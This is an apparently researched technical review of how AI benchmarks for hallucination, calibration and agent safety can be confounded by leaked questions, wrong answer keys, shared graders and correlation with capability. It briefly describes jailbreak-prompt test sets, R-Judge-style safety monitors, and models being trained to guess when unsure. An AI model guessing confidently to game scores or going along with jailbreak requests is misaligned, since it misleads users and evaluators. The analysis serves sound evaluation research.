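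A leak that reaches all three sets would still look like learning. Dividing a fixed number of questions into three sets also makes each score less precise. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a 40% score is about 1.5 points, so a 6-point jump is easy to notice. Splitting those questions three ways would raise the standard error to about 2.7 points on each score, making the same jump much easier to miss.

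Writing different questions for each quiz is easier than drawing them from different sources. Wikipedia is one of the sources for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, and other quizzes surely draw on it too, so a model that has learned more of Wikipedia should do better on all of them. This is hardly contamination, since factual quizzes are mostly meant to measure knowledge of such facts. The concern is training data that contains copies of the questions with their answers.

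A simpler way to check for leaks is to withhold some questions of the same kind. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set for this purpose. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, the public ones have probably leaked, because real knowledge or a habit of abstaining would affect scores on both sets. Artificial Analysis took a related precaution when it revised AA-Omniscience, dropping the 600 questions it had published.

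### Wrong answer keys

Suppose a fraction $e$ of a test's answer keys is wrong, the errors are spread evenly across the questions, and a model with true accuracy $A$ answers every question but never matches a wrong key. Its measured accuracy is then $A(1-e)$. Its measured false-answer rate rises by $Ae$, and so does its confidence gap if it is overconfident.

OpenAI estimates that $e$ is about 3% for SimpleQA. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grading model marked 56 of those answers wrong. They found that 15 were the grader's mistakes, 13 were the person's, and 28 came from faults in the data, mostly ambiguous questions, disagreements between reputable sources and questions with more than one right answer. If such faults acted as wrong keys in the example of 1,000 questions, the model would lose 12 of its 400 right answers, giving 38.8% accuracy,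 61.2% false answers and a gap of 41.2 points. These changes are small enough to ignore for many purposes.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* because the original had incorrect labels, an uneven spread of topics and near-duplicate questions.

The problem looks much worse in parts of Humanity's Last Exam. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition, cites a July 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. At that rate, 120 of the example model's right answers would be marked wrong, giving it a measured accuracy of 28%, a false-answer rate of 72% and a gap of 52 points. A model that answered every chemistry and biology question correctly, with full confidence, would score only about 70%. It would also seem to hallucinate on 30% of the questions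 and to be overconfident by 30 points. The more accurate a model truly is, the more its measured accuracy falls. *HLE-Verified* concludes that flawed questions bias both the reported accuracy and the reported calibration.

Hard tests are especially prone to wrong answer keys. SimpleQA kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI model replies was marked wrong. A wrong key makes correct replies look wrong, so a question with a wrong key passes this filter easily, while many sound questions are removed for being too easy. SimpleQA then had a second person answer each question independently, which probably explains why its error rate is so much lower than the one FutureHouse estimated.

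If all the wrong answer keys were in a separate capability set, the accuracy score would be just as wrong as before. But the evaluator would have a reason to suspect it, because a real loss of knowledge should also have affected the other two scores.

### A hallucination score inside a capability index

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index, which many people use to rank models by general capability. Jackson and colleagues compared this index with AA-Omniscience in 2025, when the index had ten component tests and did not include AA-Omniscience. They found that a high index score did not consistently go with factual reliability. For example, MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index and badly on AA-Omniscience, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse.

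Artificial Analysis has since added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index. The Decoder reported the change with version 4.0, which dropped three older tests. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of version 5.0.1 and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%, both measured on the same 3,000 questions. The company's results page still plots the Omniscience Index against the Intelligence Index, but part of any agreement between them now comes from the answers they share.

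The weights determine how many index points a model gains from caution. At the start of the 1,000-question example, the model would earn 4 points for its 40% accuracy and none for avoiding hallucination. After the instruction to abstain, it would earn 3.5 points for accuracy and 3.8 for avoiding hallucination. Its index would rise by more than 3 points, although the instruction adds no knowledge and the model gives fewer right answers. The leak would add only 0.6 points. In version 4.0, the top three models scored 50, 49 and 48, so a gain of 3 points can change a model's rank.

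A model that declined every question would earn 5 points from this part of the index, one more than the model that got 40% right. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, comes close to this extreme. It has the lowest hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%. A model that size can't know many expert-level facts, so it must be declining almost every question it can't answer.

Artificial Analysis could reasonably reply that knowing when not to answer is a real ability that users care about. It also publishes the two components separately, so readers can look at each on its own. But a safety suite that used the Intelligence Index to measure capability and AA-Omniscience to measure hallucination would count the same answers in both measures, and probably few of its readers would notice.

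The index has another link of this kind, a shared grader, which separate questions can't remove. The same model marks the answers to these factual questions and to HLE-Diamond, a cleaned 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam that is also in the index. If that grader is too lenient, accuracy scores rise on both tests. The effect seems small so far. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to a single newer grader in August, most models' index scores changed by less than a point, and the largest change was 2.7 points.

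### Changing the grading instead of the questions

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that a separate hallucination test would not solve the underlying problem. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. If a model assigns probability $q$ to its best guess, its expected score is $q$ for guessing and zero for abstaining. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever $q$ is above zero, even for a birthday with one chance in 365. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". If developers tune their models to such scores, they will train them to guess when unsure, and the effect of these scores will outweigh that of an extra hallucination test.

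In its announcement of the paper, OpenAI illustrates this with two of its models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. By accuracy alone the older model looks slightly better, though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model could have matched the older one's accuracy by guessing on the questions it declined and getting one in 25 of them right.

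The proposed remedy is to put a confidence target $t$ in the instructions of existing tests. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Guessing then has an expected score of

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ at 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, the same as in the Omniscience Index, and at 0.9 it is 9 points. On OpenAI's figures, a penalty of 1 gives gpt-5-thinking-mini −4 and o4-mini −51.

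The point about guessing is hard to dispute. The claim about developers is less certain, because the proof concerns the best strategy for a given test, not how companies train their models. OpenAI itself released a model that was slightly less accurate but made far fewer errors. Penalizing wrong answers removes the reward for guessing, but it doesn't fix leaked answers or wrong answer keys. A leaked answer that turns an error into a correct reply raises the score even more under the penalty than under plain accuracy, because the model avoids the penalty as well as earning the point.

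Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, goes further and scores how a model spreads its probability over all the possible answers. The Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) for one question is

$$\text{DCS} = (l_c\,p_c - l_w\,P_W)(1 - p_{\text{idk}})$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer, $P_W$ is the total probability of the wrong answers and $p_{\text{idk}}$ is the probability of "I don't know". The weights $l_c$ and $l_w$ are normally both 1, so the score runs from −1 to 1. Burns compares two models that each give the right answer a probability of 40%, and so would get the same accuracy score. The first puts 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know" and scores −0.19, while the second puts 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I don't know" and scores +0.12. If a model always puts all its probability on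 one reply and there are no partial answers, its average DCS is the Omniscience Index divided by 100.

Burns adapted 12 existing benchmarks to this score and ran six models on them. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The best model's highest score was 0.19, on a benchmark where its accuracy was 0.678. Burns reads the negative scores as a sign of a strong tendency to hallucinate, but they could also reflect weak knowledge. A model that splits its probability evenly between four options, with nothing on "I don't know", scores −0.5 even though it isn't confident in any of them. The score therefore still depends heavily on capability.

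The DCS can't replace a calibration score either. Burns distinguishes it from rules such as the Brier score, which reward honest probabilities. A model that is 60% sure of one answer and 40% sure of another has an expected DCS of 0.04 if it reports those figures, but 0.2 if it claims to be 100% sure of the first.

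## Truthfulness and calibration compared with capability across chat models

Researchers can compute two scores for many models and check whether the models that do best on one also do best on the other. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safetywashing* for dozens of language models and a wide range of safety tests. The title means presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They suspected that many safety scores allow this because the scores rise whenever a model becomes more capable.

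The study covers 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 26 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions. All are open models such as Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen 1.5, and today's leading models are far more capable. The study is still useful here because it includes both scores that share all their questions and scores that share none.

### One capability score from twelve benchmarks

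To get a single number for each model's general capability, Ren and colleagues first made a table with one row per model and one column for each of 12 benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects), GSM8K and MATH. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

They then applied principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising many columns in a few. If $s_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, the method looks for the weights $w_j$ that make the weighted sum

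$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j\,s_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j w_j^2 = 1$$

vary as much as possible from model to model. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component, and it is a simple relative of the factor models that researchers fit to benchmark scores. It accounted for 70.8% of the variance among the chat models, so one number captured most of the differences between them. The chat models' scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 to 4.85 for the largest Mixtral.

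Finally, the team computed the Spearman correlation between each safety test and the capability score, reversing safety scores where necessary so that higher meant safer. This correlation depends only on how the two scores rank the models, and runs from 100% for identical rankings to −100% for reversed ones. The 12 capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety test with a similar correlation ranks models much as another capability test would. The team called correlations below 40% low.

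By this measure, around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 82.2% for a test of whether models recognise everyday moral considerations. It was −66.8% for a test of sycophancy, or repeating whatever answer the user seems to prefer, meaning that more capable chat models tended to be more sycophantic.

### Two calibration scores from the same answers

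Ren and colleagues correlated each calibration score with accuracy on the same dataset instead of with the capability score. On MMLU, the calibration and accuracy scores therefore came from the same questions and answers. A model's confidence here is the probability it assigns to the option it chooses, not a percentage it states in words.

They used two calibration scores, and lower is better for both. One is the root-mean-square calibration error, with the same formula that Humanity's Last Exam uses. The other is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average of $(c-y)^2$ over all the answers, where $c$ is the confidence of an answer and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

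Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the root-mean-square error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The team reversed both scores before calculating the correlations, so a positive figure means that more accurate models did better on calibration. Among base models, the figures were 98.6% and 2.5%. Using the same questions to measure accuracy and calibration is therefore not sufficient for a high correlation.

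A little algebra explains the difference. Take all the answers that a model gives with confidence $c$, and let $p$ be the share of them that are right. A right answer contributes $(1-c)^2$ to the Brier score and a wrong one contributes $c^2$, so the average for these answers is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = c^2 - 2pc + p = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Averaging over all the confidence levels that the model uses gives

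$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(c-p)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\right]}_{\text{refinement term}}$$

The calibration term is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error. The refinement term depends on the model's confidence only through how the answers are grouped. It is zero if every group is entirely right or entirely wrong, and largest if every group is half right.

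Three invented models show what this does to a comparison.

| Model | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% right, always 80% confident | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 10 points |
| 60% right, always 60% confident | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 points |
| 60% right, 90% confident on half the questions and 30% on the rest, and right at those rates | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 points |

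The 90% model has the best Brier score because it is right much more often, even though it is the only model whose confidence doesn't match its accuracy. When models differ widely in accuracy, as they did in this study, the refinement term can easily outweigh the calibration term.

The last row of the table shows that the Brier score measures more than accuracy. The two less accurate models are both right on 60% of the questions and perfectly calibrated, but only one gives a user any idea which answers to distrust. That model has the better Brier score, while the root-mean-square error is the same for both.

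The simple form can give a very weak model a better score than a stronger one. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options and is right a quarter of the time scores 0.19, which is better than the 0.24 of the model that is always 60% confident. The formula in the paper avoids this by averaging the squared errors over all the options. The guesser still scores 0.19, but the other model scores 0.15 if it divides its remaining 40% evenly among the other three options. The Brier score therefore tracks accuracy even for very weak models, which probably helps explain why the correlation is as high as 95.5%.

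Ren and colleagues also repeated the analysis after temperature tuning, which adjusts a model's confidence without changing which option it ranks first. For chat models, the correlation between the Brier score and accuracy on MMLU rose to 99.9%, while the correlation between root-mean-square error and accuracy fell to −8.2%. This is consistent with the decomposition of the Brier score, since reducing miscalibration leaves a score that is mostly refinement.

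They conclude that the Brier score misleads when it compares different models, though it may isolate calibration when it compares calibration methods on one model. Even on one model, a better score can come from higher accuracy instead of better calibration. If the 90%-accurate model corrected its confidence from 80% to 90%, its Brier score would improve by 0.01. The score would improve by the same amount if the model kept its confidence at 80% and became 1.7 percentage points more accurate. An evaluator has to report the two terms separately to show which change an intervention produced.

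The 20.1% correlation is less certain than the 95.5% figure. The same correlation was 47.9% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, and 38.6% on MedQA, which uses medical exam questions. With 26 models, a rough 95% interval around 20.1% runs from −20% to 55%, and the true uncertainty is larger because many of the models are versions of one another. The correlation would probably also be higher among the overconfident models on Humanity's Last Exam.

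### What a split of the questions would show

These correlations do not show how much of the association comes from using the same questions for both measures. A direct test would compare accuracy on one half of the MMLU questions with calibration on the other half, but Ren and colleagues did not do this.

To run such a test, an evaluator divides the questions at random into halves A and B, then computes accuracy on A and calibration on each half. Across models, the evaluator correlates accuracy on A first with calibration on A, which uses the same questions, and then with calibration on B, which uses different ones. The halves are equally long, so the scores are about equally noisy. If the first correlation is higher over many random splits, the difference comes from the shared questions. If the two are the same, the correlation comes from the models and would remain on separate questions.

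For the Brier score the difference would probably be small. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit of safety tests for AI agents, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave a later set of models 500 MMLU questions. The typical standard error of a model's score was 1.6 percentage points and the standard deviation between models was 8.7 points, so chance error made up about 3% of the variance. Under the correction for shared items on the MMPI, shared chance error would contribute only about 0.03 to the correlation between two such scores based on the same 500 questions. When the team split 356 of the questions into random halves, the models' accuracy on the two halves correlated at 0.93 on average.

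If all of MMLU leaked, a random split would not reveal it, because the leak would affect both halves. Comparisons across models can also miss faults that matter a great deal for one model. Suppose 5% of the answer keys are wrong, and the model that is right 90% of the time is always 80% confident. Its measured accuracy falls to 85.5% and its calibration error shrinks from 10 points to 5.5, so the faulty keys make it look less capable and better calibrated. For an overconfident model, the same keys increase the calibration error. In a group with both kinds of model, these effects partly cancel out, and the correlation across the group may be close to zero even though the wrong keys changed both scores for every model. The low figure of 20.1% therefore does not show that sharing questions is safe when a suite is used to measure the effect of an intervention on one model.

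### TruthfulQA follows capability without shared questions

TruthfulQA, an 817-question test of common misconceptions, is not one of the 12 benchmarks in the capability score. Its multiple-choice form still had an 81.2% correlation with that score among chat models, higher than the 61.5% for MATH, which is one of the 12.

The team also correlated the safety scores with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, for the 21 of 26 chat models where they could obtain or estimate it. Training compute had a correlation of 83.1% with TruthfulQA even though it involves no test questions, so a high correlation does not require shared questions.

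Ren and colleagues also checked whether base models behave differently, since these models imitate their training text, including its falsehoods. Among base models, the correlation between TruthfulQA scores and capability was 69.7%, lower than for chat models but still as high as the average correlation between capability benchmarks. They describe TruthfulQA scores among chat models as rebranded accuracy.

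That description fits the multiple-choice form best. The team also had the models answer the TruthfulQA questions in one or two sentences, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. An answer such as "I have no comment" is truthful but not informative.

| Safety score for chat models | Compared with | Questions in common | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
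| Brier score on MMLU | Accuracy on MMLU | All | 95.5% |
| Root-mean-square calibration error on MMLU | Accuracy on MMLU | All | 20.1% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Capability score | None | 81.2% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers, truthful | Capability score | None | 32.8% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers, truthful × informative | Capability score | None | 72.9% |

The last three rows use the same dataset, but the correlation with capability ranges from 32.8% to 81.2% depending on how the models answer and what the grader rewards. A cautious model can be truthful without knowing much, which may be why plain truthfulness follows capability so loosely among chat models. Once the score also requires informative answers, most of the link returns. (Base models had the reverse pattern, with 74.7% for truthfulness and 49.6% for the product.)

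The product of the truthfulness and informativeness rates can misstate the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. *Listen to the Layers* (2026), which proposes a method for reducing hallucinations and tests it on TruthfulQA, defines the same product and treats it as that share. This is correct only if the two properties are independent. If a model declines half the questions and gives informative but false answers to the rest, it is truthful on 50% of questions and informative on 50%. The product is 25%, although none of its answers is both truthful and informative.

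Although TruthfulQA and the capability benchmarks share no questions, knowledge may not fully explain the link between their scores. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and several of the capability benchmarks ask the model to choose among options, so general skill at that format would raise both scores. Leaked test questions could also contribute to the link. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that both MMLU and TruthfulQA have probably leaked into training data, and a model trained on more of the web has had more chances to see each of them.

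### Whether TruthfulQA measures hallucination

If TruthfulQA scores follow capability this closely, there should be a good reason for classifying the benchmark as a test of something else. *CHORD* (2026), which presents a method for detecting hallucinations, calls TruthfulQA a direct benchmark for factual hallucination because each question comes with a list of known false answers, and a fluent, popular answer may be the hallucination that the question was meant to expose. *aiXamine* (2025), a safety suite, describes TruthfulQA as a test of whether models amplify misinformation from their training. It reports the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly, which another suite could equally report as capability.

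Bang and colleagues argue that TruthfulQA tests factuality, not hallucination. They count an answer as factual if it agrees with the world, and as a hallucination if it conflicts with the model's training data or the text in the prompt. In their example, a user asks a model whose training data ends in September 2023 about the latest Summer Olympics. If the model answers Tokyo, it is wrong, because the Paris games took place in 2024, but it has not hallucinated, because the answer matches its training data.

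TruthfulQA's questions cover falsehoods that many people believe and that are therefore common in training data. A model that repeats one is wrong about the world but consistent with its data. Bang and colleagues add that many of the questions have answers that change over time, so they again test knowledge of up-to-date facts. They also object that some of the answer keys are wrong, and that models now score too well for the test to distinguish between them, partly because questions have leaked.

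The strongest argument for distinguishing hallucination from false belief is that they have different remedies. Abstaining can reduce hallucination, but correcting a false belief takes better information, such as from a search tool. A model that has learned a popular myth may assign it high confidence, so an instruction to abstain when unsure will not help.

But the definition is hard to apply. Few people outside a company know what is in a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues have to assume that it includes Wikipedia when they write their own test questions. They also don't count an answer as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, and web text supports almost any popular falsehood. A false answer misleads the person who receives it whether or not it appeared in the training data. The hallucination rate defined earlier would include the errors on TruthfulQA.

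Their own tests suggest how a hallucination score could be less closely tied to capability. One asks 5,000 new questions based on Wikipedia pages. Another asks about animals, medicines, businesses and other things that do not exist, much like the invented species names from the German infection-research centre. GPT-4o answered 53% of the Wikipedia questions correctly, and the small Llama 3.1 8B answered 9%. But GPT-4o accepted the false premise in 42% of the questions about invented things, compared with 13% for Llama. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the published results on the two tests is about 0.05, with higher meaning better on both.

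This result is only suggestive because there were so few models, and they also differed in how cautious they were. The small Llama declined 83% of the Wikipedia questions, which lowered its number of correct answers there but helped it with the invented names. If all the models had been equally cautious, a link between capability and truthfulness might have appeared, with knowledge connecting the two.

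The choice of definition makes less difference than one might expect for a suite that uses MMLU for capability and TruthfulQA for hallucination. The two datasets share no questions, so the suite satisfies a rule about separate items. But a chat model that does well on one usually does well on the other, so a developer who reports gains on both after training a larger model may well have made only one improvement.

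### Agent-safety benchmarks in 2026

Wang and colleagues examined the same problem in newer tests for agents, which are models that use tools and act over several steps. They ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and also measured the models' accuracy on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

In R-Judge, one of the four, a model reads records of agents at work and judges whether each is safe. The version they used has 571 records, 301 unsafe and 270 harmless. Their scores include specificity, the share of harmless records that the model calls harmless; recall, the share of unsafe records that it calls unsafe; and balanced accuracy, the average of the two.

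Across the 20 models with usable results on both R-Judge and MMLU, the rank correlation with MMLU was +0.71 for balanced accuracy on R-Judge and +0.16 for specificity. Both R-Judge scores come from the same verdicts, so the correlation with capability depended on the scoring rule. It could also be high even though the two tests share no questions. This pattern is much the same as in the 2024 study.

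Wang and colleagues explain the difference by noting that balanced accuracy includes recall and specificity does not. This explanation is incomplete, because recall had a correlation of only +0.40 with MMLU, well below that of balanced accuracy. A likely reason is that models differ in how readily they call a record unsafe. Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 4% of the harmless records, and its balanced accuracy of 0.52 implies that it flagged nearly all the unsafe ones. The reasoning model o3-mini recognised 97% of the harmless records but only about 55% of the unsafe ones. A low threshold for calling a record unsafe increases recall and reduces specificity, so averaging the two removes much of the threshold's effect. The average then mainly reflects how well a model tells the two kinds of record apart, and this ability seems to be what correlates with MMLU.

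A low correlation with capability therefore does not by itself make a measure useful. A model that called every record harmless would have perfect specificity but be useless as a monitor. Ren and colleagues urge researchers to design safety benchmarks whose scores do not correlate with capability, but they also warn that a low correlation is weak evidence of a benchmark's quality.

The official R-Judge score is F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are justified. It correlated with MMLU at +0.76, but a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690. That is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could tell the records apart to some degree.

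All these correlations should be interpreted cautiously. Wang and colleagues call their analyses exploratory because they planned the later stages after seeing earlier results. They ran each model once per benchmark, and they describe the correlations as facts about these 20 models rather than estimates for models in general. The contrast between balanced accuracy and specificity does not depend on any single developer. When the researchers left out one developer's models at a time, the correlation with MMLU stayed between +0.66 and +0.82 for balanced accuracy and between +0.04 and +0.32 for specificity.

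The result did depend on the number of models. Across the first nine models, specificity had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, so an evaluator who stopped there would have concluded the opposite. A correlation between two of the safety benchmarks also disappeared as more models were added. With seven models, specificity on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. This looked like a trade-off. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02, and a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

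The audit also found a correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm's safety score and safety on a separate set of forbidden requests, after adjusting for MMLU and GPQA. The requests came in jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so their scores should agree, and the datasets share no questions that could explain the correlation. The estimate is based on 19 models and has a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Two other models had no usable AgentHarm score. If both had turned out very safe, the estimate would drop to +0.46 and the interval would include zero.

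## Searching benchmark texts for shared questions: the BenchHub audit

TruthfulQA's link with capability is only interesting if TruthfulQA and the capability tests share no questions. An evaluator can check this by comparing their questions' text. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with about 839,000 items in ten languages. To let people assemble custom tests from existing questions, the BenchHub team converted every item to one format and trained a language model to label each item's subject. They also searched the English and Korean items for questions that appear in more than one benchmark.

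### How the overlap measure works

The search first turns each question into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes from the text. Developers train such models to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. "What is the boiling point of water?" and "At what temperature does water boil?" share few words, but their embeddings should be similar.

The team compared embeddings by cosine similarity. If each list is an arrow in space, this is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

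$$\cos(e_i, e_j) = \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. Dividing by the lengths of both arrows means that only their directions matter. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a similarity of 0. Two identical texts have a similarity of 1.

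To measure how much of benchmark A also appears in benchmark B, the team then took three steps:

1. They picked one of six broad subjects, such as science or culture, and kept only the items on that subject.
2. For each remaining item in A, they found the most similar remaining item in B.
3. They computed the share of A's items whose best match reached a threshold of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9.

Write $A_D$ and $B_D$ for the items on subject $D$ in each benchmark, $s_i$ for the similarity between item $i$ and its best match in $B_D$, and $\tau$ for the threshold. The share is then

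$$\text{overlap of } A \text{ with } B = \frac{\text{number of items in } A_D \text{ with } s_i \ge \tau}{\text{number of items in } A_D}$$

The team restricted each comparison to one subject so that two benchmarks would not look alike merely because they cover the same broad area. This also reveals copying that an overall percentage would obscure. If A has 900 history questions and 100 mathematics questions, and B has copied all the mathematics questions, B contains 10% of A's questions but 100% of its mathematics questions. The drawback is that the comparison depends on subject labels from a model that agreed with human labels 87% of the time. An exact copy will usually get the same label as its original, but a reworded copy may get a different one and drop out of the comparison.

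### Three clusters of copied questions

Across the 31 English benchmarks, the team found 285 pairs of questions with a similarity of 0.9 or more. Raising the threshold from 0.98 to 1.00 hardly changes the count, which suggests that nearly all of these pairs are exact copies, not close paraphrases. The pairs involve at most 570 questions, well under 1% of the English items, but about 280 of the 285 pairs come from three combinations of benchmarks.

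The first combination is MMLU and SeaEval, a test of multilingual and cultural knowledge, which share questions about US civics and general knowledge. The second is GSM8K and ToolQA, a test of answering questions with external tools, which share arithmetic word problems. The third is MATH and the mathematics part of MMLU, which come from largely the same research group. (The Korean items show a similar pattern, with 103 pairs at 0.99 or above, about 90 of them in one cluster.)

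The same number of copies can be a negligible share of a large benchmark but a substantial share of a small one. Each percentage below is the number of pairs divided by the dataset size that BenchHub lists.

| Benchmarks | Copied pairs | Share of the first | Share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (14,042 items) and SeaEval (275) | about 100 | 0.7% | 36% |
| GSM8K (1,319) and ToolQA (1,545) | about 100 | 7.6% | 6.5% |
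| MATH (4,521) and MMLU (14,042) | about 80 | 1.8% | 0.6% |

These percentages are upper limits, because the team counted pairs and one question can belong to several pairs. If MMLU contained every copied question twice, 100 pairs would involve only 50 SeaEval questions, or 18% of that dataset. Anyone with the data could find the exact percentages by counting the distinct questions on each side of the pairs.

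Suppose the pairs do involve 100 different questions, the answers leak into a model's training data, and the model then gets 50 more of them right. Its MMLU score would rise by 0.4 points and its SeaEval score by 18 points. An evaluator who looked only for scores that rise together would probably miss the connection, because the MMLU change is so small. An audit therefore has to report the overlap as a share of each benchmark.

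### Capability tests paired with hallucination or calibration tests

None of the three clusters pairs a capability test with a hallucination or calibration test. The copied questions link general knowledge with cultural knowledge, arithmetic with tool use, and one mathematics benchmark with another. A suite that averaged these benchmarks would count some questions twice, but the BenchHub results don't show that any safety suite has used the same questions to test capability and either hallucination or calibration.

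TruthfulQA is one of the 31 English benchmarks. Because the three clusters account for almost all the pairs, it can share at most a handful of near-identical questions with MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and the other benchmarks. Its correlation with capability therefore doesn't come from copied questions, although this evidence can't rule out more heavily reworded ones. BenchHub doesn't include SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience or Humanity's Last Exam, so it provides no evidence about them.

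A capability test and a calibration test could share questions even if their names differ. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compares ways of estimating a model's confidence, and one of its datasets is the full test set of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. If a suite took its capability score from MMLU and its calibration score from this dataset, thousands of the questions would be the same.

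### An audit that a suite's maintainer could run

The following procedure would find most such cases before the suite reports any scores:

1. Trace where each dataset's questions came from.
2. Look for identical questions after removing differences in formatting.
3. Look for long sequences of words that two questions share.
4. Look for questions with similar embeddings.
5. Judge the uncertain pairs by hand.
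6. Assign each shared question to one axis.

No published study has tested the whole procedure on a safety suite, as far as the literature covered here shows. Most of the error rates come from searching training data for copies of test questions. That task is similar but harder, because training data is vast and contains many kinds of text.

### Tracing the origins: MMLU and MMLU-Pro

The first step is mostly reading the documentation. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) explain in *MMLU-Pro* how they built their dataset from MMLU. They ran eight small models on MMLU's 13,937 questions (by their count) and dropped the 5,886 that more than four models answered correctly. They added problems from a science and engineering website and from two datasets, TheoremQA and SciBench. They also used GPT-4 Turbo to increase the number of answer options from four to ten, and experts reviewed the result.

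The MMLU-Pro paper lists the origin of the questions in each of 14 subjects. The 14 MMLU counts add up to the reported total of 6,810 out of 12,032 questions. So 57% of MMLU-Pro comes from MMLU, and about 49% of MMLU reappears in MMLU-Pro.

The overlap varies by subject. All of MMLU-Pro's questions on law, health, history and philosophy come from MMLU, compared with 7% of those on engineering. A maintainer who wanted to use MMLU for capability and MMLU-Pro for calibration could delete the 6,810 shared questions from MMLU-Pro and keep the other 5,222. But the calibration score would then exclude law, health, history and philosophy, and a model that is well calibrated in physics can be overconfident about law. Deleting the shared items from the MMPI scales narrowed them in a similar way.

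A fault in a shared question doesn't always affect both benchmarks. The expert reviewers found 350 wrong answers among the questions from MMLU. If the answer key is wrong in MMLU but right in MMLU-Pro, the error affects only the MMLU score, but a leaked question can still raise both scores.

Tracing catches large-scale reuse that the dataset's makers acknowledge, even if they changed the format. It misses undocumented copying and cases in which two teams independently collected questions from the same old exam. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens. The remaining steps compare the questions themselves.

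### Matching identical text

To find exact copies, a program normalises each question, for example by converting it to lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces, then lists every question that appears in more than one dataset. This takes seconds even for hundreds of thousands of questions, and it would have found most of the 285 pairs in BenchHub without embeddings.

The maintainer has to decide which part of each item to compare. A program that compared the question and its answer options would miss most of the overlap between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, because 83% of MMLU-Pro items have ten options and the originals have four. Comparing only the questions finds this overlap. However, a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" can appear in many unrelated items, so for short questions the program should also compare the text of the correct answer.

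Exact matching is worth running even on data that somebody has already checked. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. The model's developers had filtered test questions out of the data, but one dataset still contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles they used to evaluate the model. They have since corrected the error.

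### Matching sequences of words

Exact matching misses a copy with one changed word, but long stretches of the original text usually remain. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a typical test to find such copies. It takes the 50-character stretch starting at each word of a question and computes the share of these stretches that appear in the other text. It classes a question as clean if the share is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or above.

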